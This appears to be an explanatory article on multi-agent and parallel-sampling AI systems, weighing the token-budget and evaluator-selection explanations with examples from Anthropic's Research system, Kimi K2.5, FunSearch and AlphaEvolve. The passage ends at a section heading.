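# When many parallel AI instances achieved research results that one did not, and why

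## What it means for many instances to do what one did not

A language model is a computer program that reads text and produces text in reply. The company that hosts one can run thousands of copies at once, and some AI research systems use many copies on a single problem. Some search the web in parallel and merge what they find. Others write thousands of candidate programs or mathematical constructions, score them and rework the good ones. In 2026, large teams of copies also proved theorems and translated known proofs into a form that a computer can check step by step. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) describes one such translation by Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic.

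People disagree about how much of the improvement comes from the number of copies. The software developer Willison (2025) used to see little reason to run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt to a strong model usually works, but changed position after reading how Anthropic built its Research system, in which several copies search the web at once. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported advantages of multi-agent systems come from extra computation that was not accounted for. Deciding between these views requires clear terms, some arithmetic, and a careful choice of which systems to compare.

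### Instances, agents and tokens

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own input and output. Two instances of the same model share everything the model learned in training, but they can receive different text. Even when given the same question, they can give different answers, because a model normally picks its words partly at random.

An agent is an instance that works in a loop. It uses a tool such as a search engine or a code runner, reads the result, chooses the next step, and continues until it judges the task done. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* notes that developers often also limit the number of rounds. An agent that rereads and corrects its own draft is still one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls a system single-agent as long as one instance controls the whole loop, whatever tools it uses and however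 much it reflects on its work.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Developers who build on these models commonly pay by the token, including for the reasoning a model produces before its visible answer and for every answer when they request several to the same prompt. A token budget limits the total across all instances, so a hundred instances that write 10,000 tokens each use a million tokens. Researchers count this total in different ways. Tran and Kiela count only the intermediate reasoning and leave out prompts and final answers, which slightly favours teams because a team has to send instructions to every member.

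The context window is the amount of text that one instance can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, or around 2,500 pages, scaling up from the estimate in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages. Instructions, documents, search results, and the model's own output all have to fit inside the window. Accuracy falls as it fills, and software that summarises older material to make room loses some detail. Ten instances have ten windows, which is one reason to divide a large job. But each instance has access only to its own window, so they have to share information through messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a "coordination tax".

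### Evaluators and Lean

An evaluator is a program or procedure that scores a candidate solution without a human. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) give circle packing as an example in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. The task is to place 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length one, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate lists the centre and radius of each circle. Finding an excellent arrangement is hard, but a short program can check that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and then add up the radii.

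Lean, a programming language, does the same job for mathematics. A person or a model writes a proof as code, and every step must follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. Lean's reference manual describes a small core program, the kernel, that only checks proofs. Other parts of Lean help to write proofs, and mistakes in those parts do not harm the result because the kernel still checks their output. Formalising a theorem means writing its statement and proof in such a language. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one that mathematicians had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before trusting it.

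The circle program returns a number, so a search can use it to rank two imperfect arrangements. Lean accepts or rejects a finished proof without measuring how close a rejected attempt came to being correct.

### Two ways to connect instances

In the orchestrator-and-workers design, one agent splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. Suppose a user wants to know which of thirty universities offer a free evening course in Latin. The orchestrator divides the list into six groups of five and writes instructions for six workers. The workers search at the same time, each in its own context window, and each returns a short table. The orchestrator merges the tables, finds that two universities are missing, and sends out another worker. Anthropic's guide stresses that the orchestrator decides how to split the task based on the question, whereas in simpler parallel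 set-ups a programmer fixes the parts in advance. The handover is the weak point because the orchestrator sees only the workers' tables. If one worker takes "free" to mean free for enrolled students, the tick in its table won't show that.

Population-based search keeps many candidate solutions, scores them, and has a model produce new candidates from some of the old ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain it with a puzzle about graphs, which are dots joined by lines. The aim is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 dots without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. A traditional program would start from a random drawing, add or remove one line at a time, and keep the changes that improve the score. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues used, instead searches among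 programs that produce drawings. It begins with a few simple programs. An evaluator scores each one by running it, counting the lines in its drawing, and subtracting a penalty for forbidden shapes. The system then shows some of the better programs to a language model, which writes altered versions, and the cycle repeats.

Searching among programs helps here because the best drawing is very regular and short code can describe it, while most of the messy, mediocre drawings have no short description. No instance needs an overview of the whole effort. A good idea passes from one instance to another only when a program containing it scores well and appears in a later prompt.

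### What repetition does by itself

In plain repeated sampling, the user asks a model the same question many times, with no connection between the instances, and keeps the best answer. The arithmetic of this method gives the baseline for judging any more elaborate one.

Suppose that one try succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

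1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries (p = 1%), its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in ten tries, 63% in a hundred, and 99% in five hundred. At first the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of tries, though it can never exceed the number of tries times p, a limit that *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives. Growth then slows, and the last four hundred tries add only 36 percentage points. Rarer successes need proportionally more tries. A model with a one in 10,000 chance needs about 10,000 tries to reach the same 63%, and if p is zero, more tries don't help.

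Five hundred runs can be almost certain to solve a problem that a single run fails 99 times out of 100, even if the runs don't communicate and the model gains no new ability. Success by many runs where one failed is therefore not, on its own, evidence of teamwork.

The formula depends on two conditions. One is that the tries must not all fail in the same way. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives only an upper limit when the chance of success varies from problem to problem around the same average. For example, if a model has a 2% chance per try of solving each of half the problems in a set and no chance of solving the rest, the average is still 1%, but the model can never solve more than half the problems, however many times it tries.

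| Tries | Every problem at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

Copies of one model make strongly correlated errors on some tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which examines rough numerical estimates, the errors of two draws from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 is perfect correlation. Averaging thirty draws was about as useful as averaging 1.1 independent ones. Agents that share a source can also share errors. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), agents extracted information from one fixed, noisy document. Averaging 32 reports instead of using one cut the variance of the error by about 18%, while a model of independent reading errors predicted about 65%. Both results concern averages, and a search that needs only one success can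 do better, but they show that another answer from the same model or source may add little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also tend to err together, especially the more accurate ones and those from the same developer, which limits the benefit of combining them.

The other condition is that something must recognise the success. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to solve mathematical word problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 tries, and for 98.4% with 10,000. To pick one answer for each problem, they tried a majority vote and a reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers. The better of these methods picked a correct answer for 40.5% of the problems with 100 tries, and for 41.4% with 10,000.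 Bay and Yearick explain that votes stop improving because, as the number of tries grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more tries only make the wrong choice more certain. A single correct attempt is enough when Lean or a suite of software tests can identify it.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Parallelism helped" can mean that the team beat one ordinary run, which is the easiest claim to establish. Brown and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repair faults in real software, and the share of faults it repaired rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. That may be all that matters to a user who wants the repair and can pay for it. But the comparison does little to explain why the team did better, because it changes the spending and the number of instances together.

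A stronger claim is that the team beat one agent when both had the same total budget of tokens, money or computation. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations let prompts, tools and budgets vary between the systems they compared, so nobody could tell what the team structure itself had contributed. Matching budgets is also difficult, because two systems given the same limit may not use the same amount. Tran and Kiela found that when they gave a single Gemini 2.5 model a large reasoning allowance, the reasoning it displayed levelled off well below that allowance, while a team given the same allowance displayed more.

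The claim may instead be that many attempts by one model beat a single attempt by a better one. Brown and colleagues reached 56% with 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 43%. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. In a separate comparison, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% of the faults for $10.80, whereas one attempt per fault with GPT-4o repaired 24% for $39. These models are now old, but this kind of comparison is still relevant to choosing which model to buy. It doesn't show how the stronger models would have done with 250 attempts.

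### A better result, or the same result sooner

Anthropic's guide gives two reasons for running instances in parallel: speed and more confidence in the answer. Accounts of successful systems often don't distinguish the two. A team gains quality if it ends with a better result than one agent with the same budget, however long each took. It saves time if it reaches a result that one agent would also have reached, but later.

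Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. With 20 threads it passed the best published bound much sooner, but it made more calls to the language model in total to get there. They recommend many threads for researchers in a hurry and fewer threads over a longer period for those who want to save money. Elapsed time can also differ greatly between methods at equal cost. Gideoni and colleagues allowed $20 per problem for each method they tested. Their two simple sampling methods took one to three hours, and a more elaborate population-based system took about ten, largely because the simple methods could spread their work more easily over many processors.

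Speed can determine whether a result is ever obtained. If a job divides perfectly, a thousand agents finish in a day what would take one agent almost three years, and no laboratory is likely to run one agent for that long. When one agent has not done such a job, the reason may only be that nobody ran it for long enough.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that a team uses far more tokens than a single run, and more reading and reasoning produce better results however the instances divide the work.

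Another explanation is selection. Many instances produce a wide range of candidates, most of them poor, and an automatic evaluator finds the rare good one. In population-based search, that candidate becomes the starting point for the next round.

On the teamwork view, how agents are organised matters in its own right. They get further when they explore different routes and share what they learn, or when they split a job too large for one context window into pieces they can finish and check separately.

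The sceptical view is that one agent with the same budget would do as well, or perhaps better, because it keeps the whole problem in a single line of reasoning and loses no information in messages between agents.

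## The view that breadth works because it spends more tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, gives the best-known statement of the token explanation. It describes the company's Research system, which searches the web and a user's own files, and says that teams of agents work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On this view, a single agent stops or fills its context window before it has read enough, while a team keeps reading.

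### One query, step by step

Anthropic's example is a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent, or orchestrator, works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context window, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens and the agent could lose the plan on a long job. The lead agent then creates workers and gives each a specific task, which here could be finding the board members of one group of companies.

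Each worker has its own context window. It searches, judges the results, searches again where something is missing, and sends back a condensed list instead of the pages it read. The lead agent combines the lists and, if they are not enough, can create more workers or change its strategy. Once it has enough, it passes the findings to a citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to find where each citation belongs. The user then receives the finished report.

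The team of agents found the correct answers, but a single agent, which had to search sequentially, did not. The newsletter writer theaiengineer, in *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, counts 65 companies on the list and estimates that a single agent would need at least 65 searches and a few hundred follow-ups. If that comes to 300 lookups of 2,000 tokens each, the total is 600,000 tokens, three times what the context window held. Five workers with 13 companies each would take in about 120,000 tokens apiece, which fits.

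In this example the team can spend more tokens, and no instance has to hold them all at once. Anthropic treats the second point as part of the first, because separate context windows let the system use more tokens.

### The gain and the bill

On an internal test of research tasks, a team of agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The team's lead agent was Opus 4, and its workers were Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller and cheaper model. The percentage is relative to the single agent's score, so it could mean a rise from 20 to 38 points out of 100 or from 50 to 95.

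Anthropic also reported that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. These are averages from general use, and the ratio on the internal test may have been different. The difference in cost would also be smaller than the difference in tokens, because the workers ran on the cheaper model. Still, the 90.2% figure does not come from a comparison with matched budgets, so it doesn't show how the single agent would have done with four times the tokens. Other researchers have since tested that question directly.

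Not all of the additional tokens go towards reading. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) summarises later guidance from Anthropic that a team uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. Part of the increase is overhead, because several agents need the same background, exchange messages, and write summaries for one another. A team that uses ten times the tokens therefore does less than ten times the research. According to the same guidance, quoted in the Korean blog post *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, some developers spent months building teams, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well.

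### What "80% of the variance" means

The most quoted evidence for the token view comes from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Anthropic found that token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variance in performance on it, and that token use alone explained 80%.

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. The share that a factor explains is

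1 − (variance of the errors that remain after predicting scores from the factor) / (variance of the scores).

A share of 80% means that someone who knew only how many tokens each run used could predict the scores fairly well. This would be true if using more tokens raised the scores, but also in other circumstances.

Token use rises together with other things that might help. An agent that searches more uses more tokens, because every search puts its results into the context window. A team uses more tokens and also has more context windows. Some of the 80% may be due to these other factors. Progress can also increase token use, since an agent may keep reading because it has found a promising trail, or give up because it has found nothing.

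The share also depends on which runs the analyst included. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points to a score, and switching to a better model also adds 10 points, an analyst who tests both models with 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens will find that tokens explain 83% of the variance. An analyst who tests both models with only 10,000 and 100,000 tokens will find that tokens explain 50%. The percentages differ because the first analyst varied tokens more, even though tokens are equally useful in both studies.

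Token use can account for most of the differences among a set of runs even when switching to a better model helps more than doubling the tokens. Anthropic's 80% figure is therefore consistent with its finding that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. In the invented example, tokens explain 83% of the variance in the first study, but doubling them adds only 3 points, while the better model adds 10.

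The upgrade result weakens the simplest version of the token view, in which a token is equally useful whichever model uses it. Anthropic says newer models multiply the efficiency of token use. However, the result does not show that an upgrade beats a team, because a team typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, not twice as many. In the example, 3.75 times the tokens would add almost 6 points.

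### Setting the budget by hand

A better test of cause is to fix the budget and measure the score. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, did something close to this with OpenAI's GPT-5 on the first 100 BrowseComp questions. They limited the number of turns, each a round of reasoning followed by tool use, and made the agent answer at the limit. Without tools, GPT-5 answered 8% of the questions correctly. With one search or page visit per turn, it answered 44% correctly within 10 turns, 55% within 25, 60% within 50 and 66% within 100.

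So a larger allowance did cause better answers, up to a point. The agent scored 70% with a limit of 150 turns and 67% with a limit of 300, and differences of that size can easily be chance on 100 questions. It also used few of the extra turns, averaging 46 with a limit of 100 and 55 with a limit of 300.

If breadth works because it spends more tokens, perhaps the best argument for teams is that they use more of a large budget. A single agent may leave much of it unused, as the Gemini model did in Tran and Kiela's tests, whereas an orchestrator that sends out ten workers spends those tokens.

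### More searches for less money

A single agent instance can also get breadth by making parallel tool calls, which many current models support. It requests several searches or pages in the same turn and receives all the results together, but it still has one context window and one line of reasoning. Before every turn, Lin and colleagues told the agent how many calls to make, and compared the results under different turn limits.

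| Calls per turn | Limit of 10 turns | Limit of 25 turns | Limit of 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% | 66% |
| 3 | 48% | 68% | 68% |
| 8 | 56% | 67% | 63% |

More calls per turn helped when the agent had few turns, but when it had plenty, three calls per turn did about as well as one, and eight did no better.

With a limit of 100 turns, the agent that made one tool call at a time cost $102.50 for the 100 questions and took about 25 minutes per question. The agent that made three calls at a time cost $65.70, took about 15 minutes per question, and scored two points higher. It also made more calls, roughly 70 per question against about 45, as estimated from the average numbers of turns. It cost less because the model reasoned once per batch of searches instead of once per search, and needed about half as many turns.

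If breadth worked only by using more tokens, this agent should have done worse. A version of the token view still holds, in which results depend on how much evidence an agent gathers, and gathering evidence usually takes tokens. Parallel calls let an agent gather the same evidence with fewer tokens.

Lin and colleagues also read the agents' records to see why parallel calls improved some answers. In a question about tuition fees at Virginia Tech, the tool for reading web pages failed to open the relevant document, and the small model that summarised pages for the agent made up an answer. The agent that made single calls accepted it. The agent that made parallel calls requested the information several times, got made-up answers that disagreed, and looked for another source. In a question about football matches, the single-call agent put every condition into one search and found little, while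 the parallel agent split the conditions into several simple searches. The researchers chose these cases by hand, so they don't show how often this happens. But in both cases, the way the agent arranged its searches mattered as well as the number of tokens.

The benefit varied between models. With three calls per turn, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 38% to 39%, and an open Qwen model went from 8% to 11%. Timing may matter too, since a schedule that started with three calls per turn and later dropped to one scored 6% higher than a constant three. That would make sense if an agent needs to search widely at first and then follow one lead.

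### A model trained to create its own team

The lead agent in Anthropic's account follows instructions that people wrote. The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further and trained its model to decide when to create workers. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the method, called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.

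Training updates only the orchestrator. The workers are copies of an earlier version of the model and stay unchanged. Kimi Team chose this design because some workers may do well even when the final answer is wrong, or badly even when it is right, so it would be hard to know which ones to reward.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating workers) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks that workers finish) + (quality of the final result).

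The first part counters an untrained orchestrator's tendency to do everything itself, which Kimi Team call "serial collapse". But a model that earns points for creating workers can create dozens of them with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that the workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counts. The training tasks were hard to finish one step at a time, but the prompts never included an instruction to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together as training went on.

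Kimi Team also changed how they measured effort. Instead of counting all the steps that a team takes, they count "critical steps". They divide a job into stages, and for each stage they add the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest worker:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker).

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start four workers, which then take 8, 10, 12 and 30 steps. The team takes 61 steps in total, but only 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into two jobs of 15, the total is still 61 and the critical steps fall to 16. Adding ten more workers with 15 steps each would then raise the total to 211 and leave the critical steps at 16.

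The measure therefore counts time but not total work. Kimi Team point out that useless workers benefit the orchestrator little, since they do not shorten the longest branch, but the measure does not penalize them either. An orchestrator trained under such a limit learns to use more tokens to finish sooner. That is a reasonable goal for a product whose users are waiting, but it makes the results hard to use as evidence about efficiency.

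Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls, according to its launch announcement. Zhang (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that K2.5's successor, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 workers and 4,000 steps. Zhang considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer products in which agents work in parallel, but they have not disclosed in their public documents whether they train their models to coordinate.

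On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires agents to collect many separate facts, the team of agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times sooner than a single agent, and its speed advantage grew as the target score rose. The team's final score was also higher, at 79.0% against 72.7%.

### The gap on BrowseComp

On BrowseComp, Kimi Team report 78.4% for a team of agents and 60.6% for a single agent, a gap of 17.8 points. That single agent could not clear its context window of about 256,000 tokens. Kimi Team also tested a single agent with a simple remedy, Discard-all, which deletes the accumulated history when the window overflows and lets the agent continue. That agent scored 74.9%.

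Four-fifths of the team's advantage disappeared once one agent could continue past the end of its context window. This partly supports the token view, because it suggests that the single agent had mostly lacked room to keep working. It also shows that an agent can get that room without a team. The remaining 3.5 points may reflect better use of what the agents found, because workers pass on selected results while Discard-all loses useful notes. They may also reflect greater token use, since Kimi Team compare the two methods by critical steps, which leave out most of a team's parallel work.

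Newer models start from much higher scores. R&D World (2026) compiled figures in June 2026 from the developers' own reports, including two pairs for Anthropic's models.

| Model | One agent | Team | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, window not cleared | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 with Discard-all | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |

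The gap of four or five points can't be compared with the 90.2% improvement from 2025, because the tests are different and a model that already answers 88% of the questions cannot improve by 90%. Comparing error rates is fairer. The Mythos 5 team left 6.7% of the questions unanswered or wrong, compared with 12.0% for the single agent, a reduction of 44%. For Opus 4.8 the reduction was 27%. Teams still help the strongest models on this kind of task, at least when the budget isn't held fixed.

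In the same table, a team of Opus 4.8 agents scored 88.5%, and a single agent running the stronger Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. As a rough comparison, building a team helped about as much on this test as moving to the better model. Which was cheaper depends on how many tokens each used, and the scores were published without token counts.

There is no such pair of scores for OpenAI. R&D World lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4%, and the review site CodingFleet lists the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro at 90.1%. These are different products, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of using several agents.

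Anthropic has since published a comparison that does count tokens, although on programming. In 2025 it had considered most coding a poor fit for teams because it has fewer parts that agents can work on separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 166 tasks from ProgramBench. The agents receive a working program and its documentation, but not its code, and have to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic compared a single agent with a team of five equals and with a lead agent that could create any number of workers. Each agent in the teams could use up to a million tokens.

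The team of five took half as long as the single agent to pass an average of 60% of the hidden tests. The lead agent with its workers saved less time but finished with the highest score of the three. Both kinds of team used more tokens than the single agent to reach a given score. Georgiev and colleagues saw the same exchange of money for time with AlphaEvolve.

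## The view that breadth works because an evaluator selects

Reading more web pages helps when the answer is already on one of them, but not when the task is to find a new mathematical construction. A language model that tries to invent one usually gets it wrong. Google DeepMind built FunSearch, and then AlphaEvolve, on the idea that a model can be wrong most of the time and still be productive, as long as a program scores every attempt and later attempts build on the best ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the model inside FunSearch as a "source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas".

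### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic wraps around, so that 1 + 2 = 0. Three different points are on a line exactly when they add up to 0 in every coordinate. The two-dimensional space has nine points, and its largest cap sets have four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to dimension 6.

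Dimension 8 has 6,561 points. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set contains a line, but it can't try every set. *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later system of the same kind, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of the points at about 10^779.

In FunSearch, the model writes only a function that assigns a priority to each point. The researchers wrote a short program that starts with an empty set and goes through the points in order of priority, adding each one unless it would complete a line. The first version of the function gives every point the same priority. If the program then takes the points in numerical order, it keeps exactly those whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, which makes 2^8 = 256 points.

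### One round of the search

1. The user provides an evaluator, the fixed part of the program, and a simple first version of the function to improve.
2. The software picks two earlier functions from its database, with a preference for high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt, lower score first, followed by the heading of a new, empty function.
3. The language model fills in the new function.
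4. The evaluator runs it and counts the points in the resulting cap set. The software discards functions that crash, run too long or produce an invalid set.
5. The database stores the remaining functions with their scores, and the software builds the next prompt.

Showing the model two examples lets it pick up a pattern that they share and extend it. The team saw little benefit from showing more than two. Many rounds run at once. A typical experiment had 15 samplers, which ran the model, and 150 evaluators.

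The scores in the following example are invented. Suppose the database holds three functions, which score 256, 320 and 384. FunSearch groups functions with identical results and picks a group by this rule:

chance of picking score s = exp(s / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all groups).

The temperature, T, sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. With T = 64, the three functions have chances of 9%, 24% and 67%. Lowering T to 32 raises the best function's chance to 87%. FunSearch lowers T as functions accumulate and then resets it to its starting value, so it alternates between favouring its best functions and choosing weaker ones more often.

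Say the software draws the functions that score 320 and 384, and the model writes four new ones.

| New function | Outcome of the run | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Crashes | Discards it |
| B | 304 points | Stores it, though it will rarely appear in a prompt |
| C | 384 points | Stores it with the existing function that scores 384 |
| D | 400 points | Stores it as the new best |

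Three of the four attempts brought no improvement, but the search still progressed. With T = 64, function D now has a 42% chance of being selected at each draw.

### Why it helps to keep partial progress

Suppose a good solution needs 15 separate improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of finding the next one in any try. If it has to find all 15 in a single try, and the chances are independent, it succeeds once in 10^30 tries. If an evaluator recognises each improvement and the search continues from there, each one takes 100 tries on average, so all 15 take about 1,500.

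The number 15 comes from *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the system needed 15 successive changes to arrive at one of its programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. The 1% is invented, and a real model can make several improvements at once. But the example shows how this kind of search could beat repeated sampling, in which every try starts from the beginning.

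It also depends on each improvement raising the score. An evaluator that only accepts or rejects gives no signal until all 15 are in place. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving out of FunSearch's reach because they saw no good way to score a partial proof.

The search can also get stuck at a function that every small change makes worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. If it always built on its current best, it would stay at that function.

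### Keeping the population varied

To avoid getting stuck, FunSearch divides its functions into separate subpopulations called islands. Every island begins with the same simple function, and prompts never mix functions from different islands. Every four hours, the software empties the half of the islands whose best scores are lowest and restarts each with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. These resets replace searches that are stuck and let promising ones run longer. In the invented example, an island whose best function scored 352 might be emptied and restarted from D.

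The supplement to the FunSearch paper reports a test of the islands on a related task, whose largest possible answer has 3,003 vectors. Two of five runs with multiple islands found the complete answer, while none of the five runs with a single island did. This difference could be due to chance, since two successes among ten runs would both fall in the multiple-island group 22% of the time if islands made no difference. The runs with multiple islands also found larger sets on average, which makes a real benefit more likely.

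AlphaEvolve combines islands with a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, even when another kind scores higher. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures can help even when only one matters. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures are built differently, and that showing the model this variety leads it to propose more varied changes.

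### What FunSearch found, and at what cost

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs reached that size. At that rate, one run has about a 3% chance of success, and a researcher would need about 24 runs for an even chance. So even with an evaluator and islands, FunSearch relied on many runs as well as the many functions within each run.

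The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model. According to the supplement, renting computers for a two-day run of two million samples would cost $800 to $1,400. If the cap-set runs cost about the same, all 140 would cost $112,000 to $196,000 in total.

Other tasks were easier. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like C^n in dimension n, but nobody knows C exactly. The best lower bound on C had been 2.2180 and the best upper bound was 2.756. All 15 of FunSearch's runs on this problem improved the lower bound.

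People contributed to the final figure. FunSearch's first success gave 2.2184. The researchers read the winning function, noticed that it handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three, and checked that rotating the coordinates within any group left the resulting set unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to symmetric solutions, and it reached 2.2202. They could spot the symmetry because the output was a short, readable program, which was much easier to interpret than a list of more than 200,000 vectors would have been.

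To test how much the language model contributed, the team replaced it with random edits to the code and left the rest of the system in place. On the task with 3,003 vectors, these runs stalled at least 240 short of the maximum, even after more than 50 million programs. Selection with random edits therefore reached at most 92% of the maximum. This was better than the researchers had expected, though they had tuned the edits with FunSearch's own solutions in view. StarCoder, a weaker language model, never found the complete set either, but its runs came close enough to improve the previous bound on C.

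Computing power alone did not substitute for the model either. On a smaller version of the task, the team ran 1,024 copies of a conventional solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each, and none succeeded. FunSearch solved it in three of five runs.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov and colleagues published AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It follows the same cycle as FunSearch with fewer restrictions.

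| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One function, up to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Larger models | No benefit | Better results |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs | Also scores, test output, instructions and research papers |
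| Scores per program | One | Several |

The model usually proposes specific replacements in the existing code instead of rewriting all of it. The system can evaluate programs in stages, with easy tests first, so that it uses little computing time on poor ones. This matters because some programs take around 100 hours of computing to score, and a million such evaluations would take more than 11,000 years on one machine.

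AlphaEvolve used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied many ideas, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. In tests, results were worse when the team used only a small model or removed any other main component.

Part of the drop from millions of samples to thousands comes from a change in what the programs do. FunSearch's functions built a cap set directly. For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program receives the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One call to the model can therefore start an ordinary computer search through millions of candidates. The winning programs tend to make large improvements early on and fine adjustments later. AlphaEvolve uses fewer samples from the model than FunSearch, but it doesn't necessarily examine fewer candidates.

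### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, including when they train and run language models. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating each 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of blocks, and using his method both on the grids and on the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

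AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers (numbers that may include the square root of −1), and so for ordinary numbers too. Some earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but they do not work when the entries are themselves matrices, which rules out applying them repeatedly to larger matrices. When AlphaEvolve's method is applied repeatedly, the number of multiplications for n×n matrices grows like n^2.792 instead of n^2.807, a saving of about 2% per application.

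The evaluator had to reward progress before any program reached 48 multiplications. It scored each program by the lowest number of multiplications it achieved and by how many of its random starting points reached that number. A program that reached 49 more reliably than its parent therefore scored higher, even though it had found nothing new. The evaluator also rounded the entries of each method to whole or half numbers so that it could confirm an exact result. AlphaEvolve improved the best known counts for 14 matrix sizes.

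### Touching balls and other constructions

The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems, including that one. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the matched results probably cannot be improved.

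These figures compare AlphaEvolve with what people had found before, not with a simpler search that uses the same model, evaluator and budget. Either method may beat a record that few people have tried to break.

### Savings at Google

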